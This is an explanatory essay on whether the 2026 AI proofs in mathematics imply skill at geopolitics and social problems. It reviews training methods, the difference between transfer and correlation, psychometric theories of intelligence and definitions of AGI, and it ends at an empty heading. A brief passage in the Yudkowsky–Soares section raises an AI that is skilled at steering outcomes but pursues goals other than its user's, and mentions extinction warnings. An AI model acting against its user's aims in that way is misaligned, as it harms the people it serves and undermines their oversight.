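# Does skill in mathematical discovery carry over to geopolitics and social problems?

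## The question and the terms it needs

During 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems settled several problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. The systems were large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write text, including computer code and mathematical proofs. Their success has led people to ask whether this ability extends to other kinds of problems, such as predicting a war or brokering a treaty.

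Three of the results drew most of the attention. In May, OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, with a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that limits how far the prime numbers can depart from their average distribution.

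### What the proofs show about ability

Erdős thought that the number of unit distances among n points in a plane, meaning pairs of points exactly 1 apart, could grow only barely faster than n. His proposed limit was n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's own best arrangement, a square grid, rests on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems from algebraic number theory, a field where few people would have looked for help with points in a plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.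 They credited crucial ideas, in retrospect, to earlier number theorists, but described letting the number systems grow without limit as a new step. The model had therefore applied known tools to a distant problem and added to them.

The Navier–Stokes proof took far more computing and more human guidance. OpenAI ran groups of agents, copies of a model that can run code and send each other messages. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents from other problems after a related one was solved, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had made fluid equations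 break down by stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions, though only with an outside force that was not smooth.

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that its final theorem was the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and ran several independent checkers over it. Alpöge said that he first guided the work to the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, so mathematicians know that the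 hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why.

All this is strong evidence that the systems can reason at great length towards a fixed target, but much weaker evidence that they can choose the target. Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that people gave the systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. The Algorithmic Bridge adds that solving the Riemann hypothesis would not make the solver Riemann's equal, because Riemann had to think of the hypothesis first.

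People moved on to politics partly because AI had progressed so quickly in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that by late November AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in under three months. Few had expected such rapid progress. Kai Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have some of the most accurate records in forecasting tournaments, had estimated a 10 percent chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of the year.

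Kit Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI has now overtaken people in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. If all mental tasks could be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, a machine that surpassed people at the hardest task would also surpass them at every easier one, including diplomacy. Whether such a scale exists is disputed. Kenneth Silber, in *Politics Is Harder Than Math*, suspects that language models may struggle with knowledge that people use but cannot put into words, such as how to get home through half-familiar streets. He also considers it unknown how well the models will handle ambiguous questions.

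### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers set those numbers in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer splits a very large body of text into short pieces called tokens. At each position, the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, a procedure shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The text includes textbooks and proofs, but also treaties, election coverage, diplomats' memoirs and arguments between strangers, so the model has learned a great deal about politics before anyone gives it a mathematics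 exercise.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which turns it from a program that only continues text into one that responds to requests.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. If it writes sixteen solutions to a calculus problem and four reach the right value, training makes the steps in those four more likely, whether or not a person would have solved the problem that way. The method can therefore take a model beyond the examples people have written, if the reward is sound.

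Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can supply the reward. A short program can compare a final number with the answer key, and Lean can check a whole proof. Researchers call this kind of reward verifiable. Checking takes little computation, so a developer can train a model on enormous numbers of problems, and a fluent but wrong answer earns no reward. No program can check a peace plan this way. Developers can ask people to rate the plan, or train a second model to predict their ratings, but the raters judge how the plan reads, years before anyone learns whether the peace held.

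OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance result as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, so the result evidently did not require a specialised system. But the description does not specify how much mathematics the training included, so outsiders cannot determine from it which stage of training produced the skill or what else that stage might have improved.

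### Correlation, transfer and what limits results

"Does skill in mathematics carry over?" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

The question can be about correlation: whether people or models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at social tasks. Suppose a hundred students take an algebra test and then bargain in pairs over the price of a used car. If the students with higher marks also tend to get better deals, the two skills correlate, but the result doesn't show why.

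The question can also be whether training in mathematics makes someone better at those tasks. This would be an example of transfer, a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. To test for it, a researcher could take two identical copies of a model, train one on mathematics problems for another month and the other on something unrelated to either skill for the same length of time, and then give both the same bargaining exercise. If the copy with the extra mathematics training does reliably better across repeated runs, that training has transferred.

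Psychologists call it near transfer when training helps with a task that closely resembles the trained one, as when practice in algebra helps with the equations in a physics course. In far transfer, the new task has little in common with the training. An example would be practice in algebra making someone better at bargaining. The difference is one of degree. Schools once taught Latin and mathematics in the belief that they strengthened reasoning in general. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth disputed this in 1901, arguing that training in one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have elements in common.

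Whether greater ability would change the outcome depends on what limits results, which has to be found out case by case. Suppose two countries need 100 days to settle a dispute over a shared river. Their experts' analysis takes 20 of those days, and the other 80 go to consulting farmers, waiting for cabinets to meet and getting the agreement through two parliaments. An adviser who finished the analysis instantly would reduce the total to 80 days. No adviser could produce a treaty if one parliament would reject every possible agreement, but a better adviser could make one possible if that parliament would accept an arrangement nobody has thought of yet.

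Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the next is yes. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, a newer model has usually had more computing power, more text and better training methods, any of which can raise its scores in both mathematics and bargaining. The scores would then correlate even if mathematics training did nothing for bargaining. Transfer would not guarantee an effect on the world either. The copy with a month of extra mathematics might win every bargaining exercise and still make no progress on the river dispute.

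A lack of transfer from mathematics also would not rule out AI systems that are skilled at social problems. Even if mathematics training did nothing for bargaining, a developer could still train a model on bargaining directly, and the resulting skill might matter a great deal. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not settle these questions by itself, since it involves one system and one kind of task, with no copy of the system for comparison and no social outcome to observe.

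### Which parts of politics researchers can test

Geopolitics, the contest among states for power, territory and resources, involves many different tasks, as does reducing poverty or crime. Some of these tasks depend mainly on skills that researchers can measure.

Forecasting is the easiest to score. A researcher asks for the probability that two countries will sign a ceasefire before 1 March, then compares the answer with what happened. In negotiation studies, each player can receive a private sheet that assigns points to every possible term, and the researcher counts the points each player wins. To measure persuasion, researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after they read a message, and compare the change with that of a group who read something unrelated. Each test replaces a slow, complicated activity with a short one that can be scored, so a high score is only partial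 evidence of skill at the real activity.

Even the parts of geopolitics and social problems that can be scored differ from mathematics, because people may react to a forecast as soon as it appears, while publishing a claim about prime numbers doesn't change them. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* gives the example of India's central bank. If the bank warns that inflation will last, bond yields may rise and credit may tighten before the bank changes its interest rate. A model can try to allow for such reactions, but some of the error is irreducible, meaning that no forecaster could remove it with the information available.

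Other parts of politics are hard or impossible to test. One is setting aims. People with the same facts can disagree about whether a country should accept slower growth for cleaner air because they value different things, and there is no agreed answer to score them against. Another is holding power, which depends on votes, laws, money and force that a laboratory exercise cannot provide. A third is carrying out policy, which takes years and many people, and researchers can seldom find an otherwise identical country without the policy for comparison.

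The Manhattan Project gives some idea of how much of the work can lie outside the thinking. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, writes in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that the Los Alamos laboratory, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, took 4 percent of the project's cost, while plants for making uranium and plutonium took 80 percent. Cost is only a rough guide to importance, since there would have been no bomb without the laboratory, but the physicists could not have produced the plants by thinking alone.

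### Three views of the mathematical results

The first reading of AI's 2026 proofs is that they come from a general ability that will also apply to social problems. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medalist, leaned this way in Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, where he guessed that a model able to solve Navier–Stokes "will be capable of doing lots of other things".

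The opposing view is that skill is built separately in each domain, wherever training material and clear feedback exist. AI would then have a jagged profile, far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem easier. Williams takes this possibility seriously and imagines models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

Mukunda's argument belongs to a third view, that progress on social problems is limited by slow feedback, scarce resources and the need for other people's consent, as well as by intelligence. Someone who holds this view can believe either that ability is general or that it is specific to each domain.

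## How researchers define and measure general intelligence

People who argue about whether AI's mathematical ability is general can mean different things by "general". Psychologists developed the idea of general intelligence to describe differences among people, and computer scientists later wrote definitions for machines. A system that proves great theorems but negotiates badly would count as generally intelligent under some of these definitions but not others.

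### Spearman's g factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects seemed unrelated. He measured the pattern with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no such relationship. In his data, mathematics correlated at 0.64 with English, 0.67 with French and 0.51 with music, and every other pair of measures had a positive correlation too. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many other sets of mental tests.

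Spearman explained the correlations between test scores by proposing a general ability, g, that contributes to every test, plus a specific ability for each one. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, estimates the common factor that best accounts for a table of correlations. It also gives each test a loading, the correlation between scores on that test and the factor. In Spearman's data, the loading is 0.75 for mathematics and 0.80 for English. If g is all that two tests share, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. For mathematics and English the product is 0.60, close to the 0.64 that he observed.

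Variance measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and the square of a test's loading is the share of that variance that g explains. A loading of 0.75 for mathematics therefore means that g explains about 56 percent of the variance in mathematics scores. Across a whole set of tests, g typically explains 40 to 50 percent. In one Scottish sample that took a standard adult intelligence test, loadings ranged from 0.83 for vocabulary to 0.48 for a timed symbol-copying task, and g explained about 48 percent of the variance overall. Narrower abilities and chance accounted for the rest.

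A hypothetical example shows what this could mean for mathematicians in politics. Suppose that mathematics has a loading of 0.8 on g, persuasion has a loading of 0.3, and nothing else links them. Their correlation is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and if scores follow a bell curve, about 1 person in 740 scores at least 3 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics. Someone exactly 3 above would have an expected persuasion score 0.24 × 3 = 0.72 standard deviations above the mean. This is about the 76th percentile, far less exceptional than their mathematical skill. Individuals would vary widely around that expected score, and about 23 percent of people with such mathematical talent would be less persuasive than the average person.

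The result depends heavily on the loading for persuasion. If that loading were 0.6, the expected score would be 1.44 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 93rd percentile. Finding out which figure is more accurate would require testing both skills in the same people, which ordinary intelligence tests do not do. None of the eleven parts of the Scottish test, for example, involved persuasion or bargaining.

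Spearman's theory can therefore account for a person who proves great theorems but negotiates badly. The theorems suggest a high g, and the poor negotiating may reflect a weak specific ability. The theory can't yet explain the same gap in a machine, because g describes differences within a population, and the loadings found in people may not hold for AI models. Researchers would have to test many models and look for a common factor among their scores. Some have done so, although *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has largely ignored the research on human tests.

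### Other explanations of the correlations

The correlations do not prove that a single ability causes them. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson accepted Spearman's data but thought that the mind consists of very many small, independent elements, and that each test uses a sample of them. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and a mathematics test uses a random 640 of them while a persuasion test uses a random 90. On average the two tests will share about 58 elements, which gives a correlation of 0.24, the same as in the example with g. The main objection to Thomson's theory is that nobody has identified the elements, so the theory can fit almost any table of positive correlations.

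In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism. In their model, abilities start out independent, but growth in one helps the others grow. A child who reads well can learn more arithmetic from a book, and the arithmetic later helps with science. Children who are good at one subject therefore tend to be good at the others, even though no common ability is behind it. The model suggests that the correlations should strengthen as children get older. Gilles Gignac tested this prediction in 2014 and found the general factor about as strong in small children as in adults, which counts against at least the simplest form of mutualism.

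These explanations have different implications for training. If Spearman was right, practicing mathematics could improve a person's mathematics without changing g, and other skills might not benefit at all. If Thomson was right, practice could help with any task that uses the same elements. Under mutualism, getting better at mathematics would directly help other abilities develop.

### Multiple intelligences and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

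Some psychologists think intelligence should not be defined as a single general ability. In 1983 the psychologist Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature. In Gardner's terms, a system that proves theorems but negotiates badly has strong logical-mathematical intelligence and weak interpersonal intelligence, and there is no reason to combine the two into one score.

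Gardner's critics reply that most of his intelligences correlate when psychologists measure them. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on a common factor, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests had lower loadings. The interpersonal result is some evidence for a link between mathematical ability and social understanding. But a person can do well on a test of social understanding and still be a poor negotiator.

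Another American psychologist, Robert Sternberg, divided intelligence into analytical, creative and practical intelligence. He argued that conventional tests measure mainly the first and miss the unspoken know-how that people use at work, such as when to press a colleague. Sternberg could describe the system in the test case as analytically strong and practically weak. Linda Gottfredson replied in 2003 that the evidence for a separate practical intelligence came from a few narrow studies, and that conventional tests also predict success in practical work.

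Most test designers now use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, which includes both g and separate abilities. Spearman's critics had found early on that some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than g alone can explain. The model accounts for this by arranging abilities in three layers. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Two vocabulary tests, for example, share a narrow ability, a broad ability and g. Cattell and Horn left g out of their own model, so researchers can accept the broad abilities and still doubt g.

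*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the model, which has 16 broad abilities. They include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, short-term memory and smell, but not negotiation or persuasion. The system in the test case would probably score very high on quantitative knowledge and fluid reasoning. Its poor negotiating would affect its scores only if it came from a weakness in one of the 16 abilities, such as a poor memory for what the other side had said.

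### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program, without using people as the standard. They drew on dozens of earlier definitions and settled on the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

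Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example, with a reward for winning.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
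- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment has in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best. They point out that intelligence tests already reward choosing the simplest explanation. The correct answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

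Legg and Hutter's measure gives specialists low scores. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue would fail in almost all others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it could learn a little in a great many environments.

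A system that could only prove theorems would likewise have very low universal intelligence, however great the theorems. If it also learned quickly in most simple environments, its score would be high, and its poor negotiating would hardly affect it. Total failure in an environment with a complexity of 30 bits lowers an agent's score by at most about a billionth of a point, and a realistic negotiation with a person would surely take a far longer program to describe. In principle the formula counts every social skill, since E includes any social situation that a computer can describe, but it gives all of these situations almost no weight.

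That result depends on the preference for simplicity, which not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. A real test has to approximate Υ with a limited sample of environments, as Legg and Veness set out to do in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Legg and Hutter were also unsure how well people would score, since human brains are so specialised for the information that human senses provide.

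### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought most tests of AI measured the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much new situations differed from those it had practised on. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally on tasks new to both, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

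Chollet separates skill from intelligence because a developer can make a program more skilled without making it more intelligent, either by writing knowledge into it by hand or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. With enough examples of a video game, a program could play well by looking up the most similar situation it had seen and copying the response. It would be very skilled but have almost no ability to handle anything new.

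Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used more general abilities to learn it, and those abilities would also help with many other tasks. Deep Blue played chess well without them, although researchers in the 1970s had expected that a machine would need them. Its methods turned out to be of little use beyond similar board games.

In Chollet's formal version, an intelligent system practises on a task and produces a program for it. The program is then frozen and has to handle new situations without the system's help. Skill is the program's average score in those situations. Intelligence is a property of the system that wrote the program, and depends on how much knowledge and practice the system needed to write a good one.

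Proving great theorems would therefore not show how intelligent the system in the test case is. It is harder for a system to prove an open conjecture through practice alone than to win at chess that way, because no training text contains the proof. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which applied tools from one part of mathematics to a distant problem, is evidence of some ability to generalise. But to measure how efficiently the model learns, a researcher would also need to know how much mathematics it had practised on, which OpenAI has not published. Bad negotiating would be just as ambiguous a sign of the system's intelligence, since it might come from a lack of practice. A fairer test would be to invent a bargaining game, give the system and some people the same few practice rounds, and compare how much they improve.

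Chollet proposed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out, from a few examples, the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. It assumes only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after, about objects, small numbers, simple geometry and goal-directed behaviour. The puzzles avoid language, so they don't test persuasion or negotiation.

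Learning speed may not be all that people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts it as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. People might well consider a diplomat who took thirty years to become a superb negotiator intelligent in that field. Chollet offered his definition as useful for research, not as the only correct one.

### The 2025 definition of AGI

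*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as an AGI if it has at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities from psychology, and McGrew is a co-author. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, the definition leaves out six of McGrew's 16 abilities, those tied to particular senses, movement or specialist knowledge, and rearranges the others into ten. Each is worth 10 percent, and a system that reaches 100 percent is an AGI.

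Hendrycks and his co-authors scored two OpenAI models, both older than the systems behind the 2026 proofs:

| Ability (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
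| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 already had the full 10 percent for mathematics, because the tasks run only from arithmetic to calculus. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. The scale can show whether a model has reached the level of an educated adult in mathematics, but not how far it exceeds that level.

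Social ability makes up a small part of the score. Hendrycks and colleagues treat empathy as part of common sense and the recognition of facial expressions as part of vision. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, is worth 2 percent of the score. In one sample question, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy and walks to the till. The model has to determine whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 received the full 2 percent. No task specifically tests negotiation or persuasion.

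The system in the test case could therefore score 100 percent and count as an AGI while still negotiating badly. A defender of the definition could answer that such a system is unlikely, since anything with good reasoning, memory, planning and theory of mind should be able to negotiate. But this assumes that the component skills combine into the social one, which is part of the dispute. The score can also conflict with the definition's wording. If an ordinary well-educated adult can negotiate competently, a system that cannot do so has not matched that adult's versatility.

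Adding up the ten scores can also let strength in one ability hide a serious weakness in another. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues for averages that fall more sharply when one score is very low. With a geometric mean, for instance, GPT-5's overall score would be zero because it scored zero for storing memories. Poor negotiating skill would still not affect the result, because negotiation is not one of the ten abilities scored.

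*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions that still relies on the 2025 results, raises a different doubt about the definition, which does not specify whether a system must act on its own or may depend on a person's prompts. The difference would matter a great deal in a negotiation, where a model might give excellent advice whenever someone describes the situation and asks for it, yet fail to detect on its own that the other side's position has changed.

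### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate performance and breadth separately. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their scale for performance has five levels above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
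- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional: at or above the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every person.

Systems are classed by breadth as narrow if they perform a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and as general if they perform a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT and similar models of 2023 were general, but only at the Emerging level, because they were competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, and weaker at most others.

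A system that outperformed every mathematician would be superhuman in that field, but its general rating would depend on everything else it could do. Morris and colleagues do not fully settle how much one failure should count. They write that a system fails to reach a level if it cannot do tasks that people typically can, but they also expect the pass mark to be below 100 percent of tasks, since people's abilities are uneven too. The system in the test case could probably still be a Competent AGI if negotiation were its only weakness, but not if it were equally poor at most other social tasks.

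Unlike Chollet, they rate what a system can do regardless of the process behind it, so a skill counts even if a developer needed huge amounts of data to produce it. They do require the ability to learn new skills, but as one task among many.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that the DeepMind scheme classifies systems as either narrow or general. Many AI systems, including the one in the test case, could fall between the two.

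Morris and her colleagues did not build a test for their levels. They wanted a future test to cover understanding of oneself and others, including theory of mind. They did not name negotiation, but they leaned towards including persuasion despite the risk that people would use the results to build more manipulative systems.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a DeepMind framework from March 2026 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), divides mental ability into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and problem solving. One is social cognition, which includes theory of mind, cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. The framework doesn't list mediation (helping other parties agree) or coalition building. A system would take the same tests as a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and its profile would show what percentage of them it beat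 in each faculty.

The system in the test case might beat 99 percent of people in problem solving and fewer than half in social cognition. Burnell and colleagues would then conclude that it had not matched the generality of human intelligence. But the result would depend on how they combined the scores. A system that negotiated badly might still get a respectable average for social cognition if it was good at persuasion and theory of mind.

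The profile would also depend on what counts as the system. Burnell and his co-authors prefer to test an AI together with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from thousands of agents and the staff who directed them. Testing a single agent could give a very different profile from testing the agents and staff together, and neither test would isolate the staff's contribution.

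Nobody can yet measure the whole profile reliably. Burnell and his co-authors found useful tests of problem solving, perception and knowledge, but large gaps in the tests for social cognition, attention, learning and awareness of one's own thinking. They also note that researchers don't yet know how much a weakness in one faculty affects a system's performance in real work.

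## The case that one general ability carries over

On the day in September 2026 when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Timothy Gowers guessed that AI would be capable of "lots of other things". He told Mint that the dream of a human role in mathematics had not quite died, but he added, "I certainly don't want to say it's not all over". He did not say what the other things were or give reasons for his guess. One argument for it is that the problem had defeated excellent mathematicians for generations, so a mind that can solve it is unlikely to be good at nothing else. That is a safe assumption about a person but a less safe one about a machine, since Deep Blue was very good at chess and could not play checkers.

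Gowers had also been cautious about AI's mathematics. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that he called OpenAI's solutions to ten problems extraordinarily impressive, but pointed out that the famous results were counterexamples. A counterexample needs only one object that breaks a rule, whereas a proof, such as the Riemann proof in November, has to show that the rule never fails.

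### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a fuller account of why ability might spread. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's companion website, they define intelligence by two kinds of work it does, prediction and steering. Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. The stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers a board towards checkmate, although neither works internally like a brain. In these terms, forecasting an election is mostly prediction. Negotiation and persuasion are steering, but they depend on predicting how other people will react.

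Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predictions about any subject can share one scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose a forecaster believes that a ceasefire has an 80 percent chance of holding. If her score were the probability itself, she would do better by exaggerating, since announcing 100 percent would score 0.8 on average and announcing 80 percent only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. With the natural logarithm, she does best by announcing what she believes. Announcing 80 percent scores −0.50 on average, 90 percent scores −0.54, and 100 percent brings an infinite loss if the ceasefire fails. Developers use the same rule to pretrain language models, whether the next word is in a proof or a peace treaty. Because there is only one reality to predict, Yudkowsky and Soares expect minds with the same information to converge on the same predictions as they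 improve.

Steering has no such common standard, because agents can aim at different outcomes. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. An AI could therefore become a superb negotiator without wanting what its user wants.

In *Isn't intelligence overrated?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates people from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. This is their reply to the common objection that charming politicians run the world and clever people mostly don't. They argue that charisma comes from the brain, as engineering skill does.

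That definition makes charm part of intelligence, but it also makes a mathematical proof evidence of only one part. Brains also produce eyesight, and the Riemann proof is little evidence that Claude can judge distances in a photograph. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need to claim that one mechanism does many jobs. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) offers as evidence that roughly the same genes gave people the brains to chip handaxes and, much later, to invent nuclear reactors. Bees, by contrast, can build hives but not dams. If every task needed its own specialised brain area, people could not have built a reactor without first evolving an area for it.

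*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates a possible reusable mechanism. Alice, who has just moved to a town, memorises the route to each shop, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited, avoid traffic, and perhaps even design the streets of another town. A model that learned mathematics the way Beth learned the town might have picked up habits of thought that also work on a border dispute.

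It is uncertain whether current models learn in Beth's way. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature theory of generality. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), written before the 2026 proofs, they guessed that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a child and relied on a vast number of shallower memorised patterns. Our ancestors had to win allies and settle quarrels long before anyone did algebra, so the human example shows that brains shaped partly by social life could learn mathematics. It is weaker evidence that a system shaped by mathematics could master social life.

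### Legg and Hassabis on generality

Shane Legg, co-author of the universal intelligence formula, and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also expect AI to become general. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg describes current systems as uneven. They can use some 150 languages but are weak at learning a job over time, or at telling which of two cars is bigger when one is further away. He sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing these weaknesses and expects developers to do it within a number of years, with new kinds of data and new algorithms.

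Hassabis summarised his plan in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." He mainly means science by "everything else." In December 2025 he defended the idea of general intelligence against Yann LeCun, a machine-learning pioneer who thinks human intelligence is specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis argued that brains and large AI models can in theory learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. He added that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the 747. His argument is about what a system could learn, so it can be true of a model that has not yet learned to negotiate.

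Neither Hassabis nor Legg treats success in mathematics as sufficient for AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes Hassabis saying in January that AI was nowhere near human-level generality, however many Erdős problems it solved. A general system would need all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent a theory like Einstein's. By October, after several of the famous proofs, he expected such a system within two to three years. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* records Legg saying in September that it was too early to say AGI had been achieved.

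### The argument from general-purpose models

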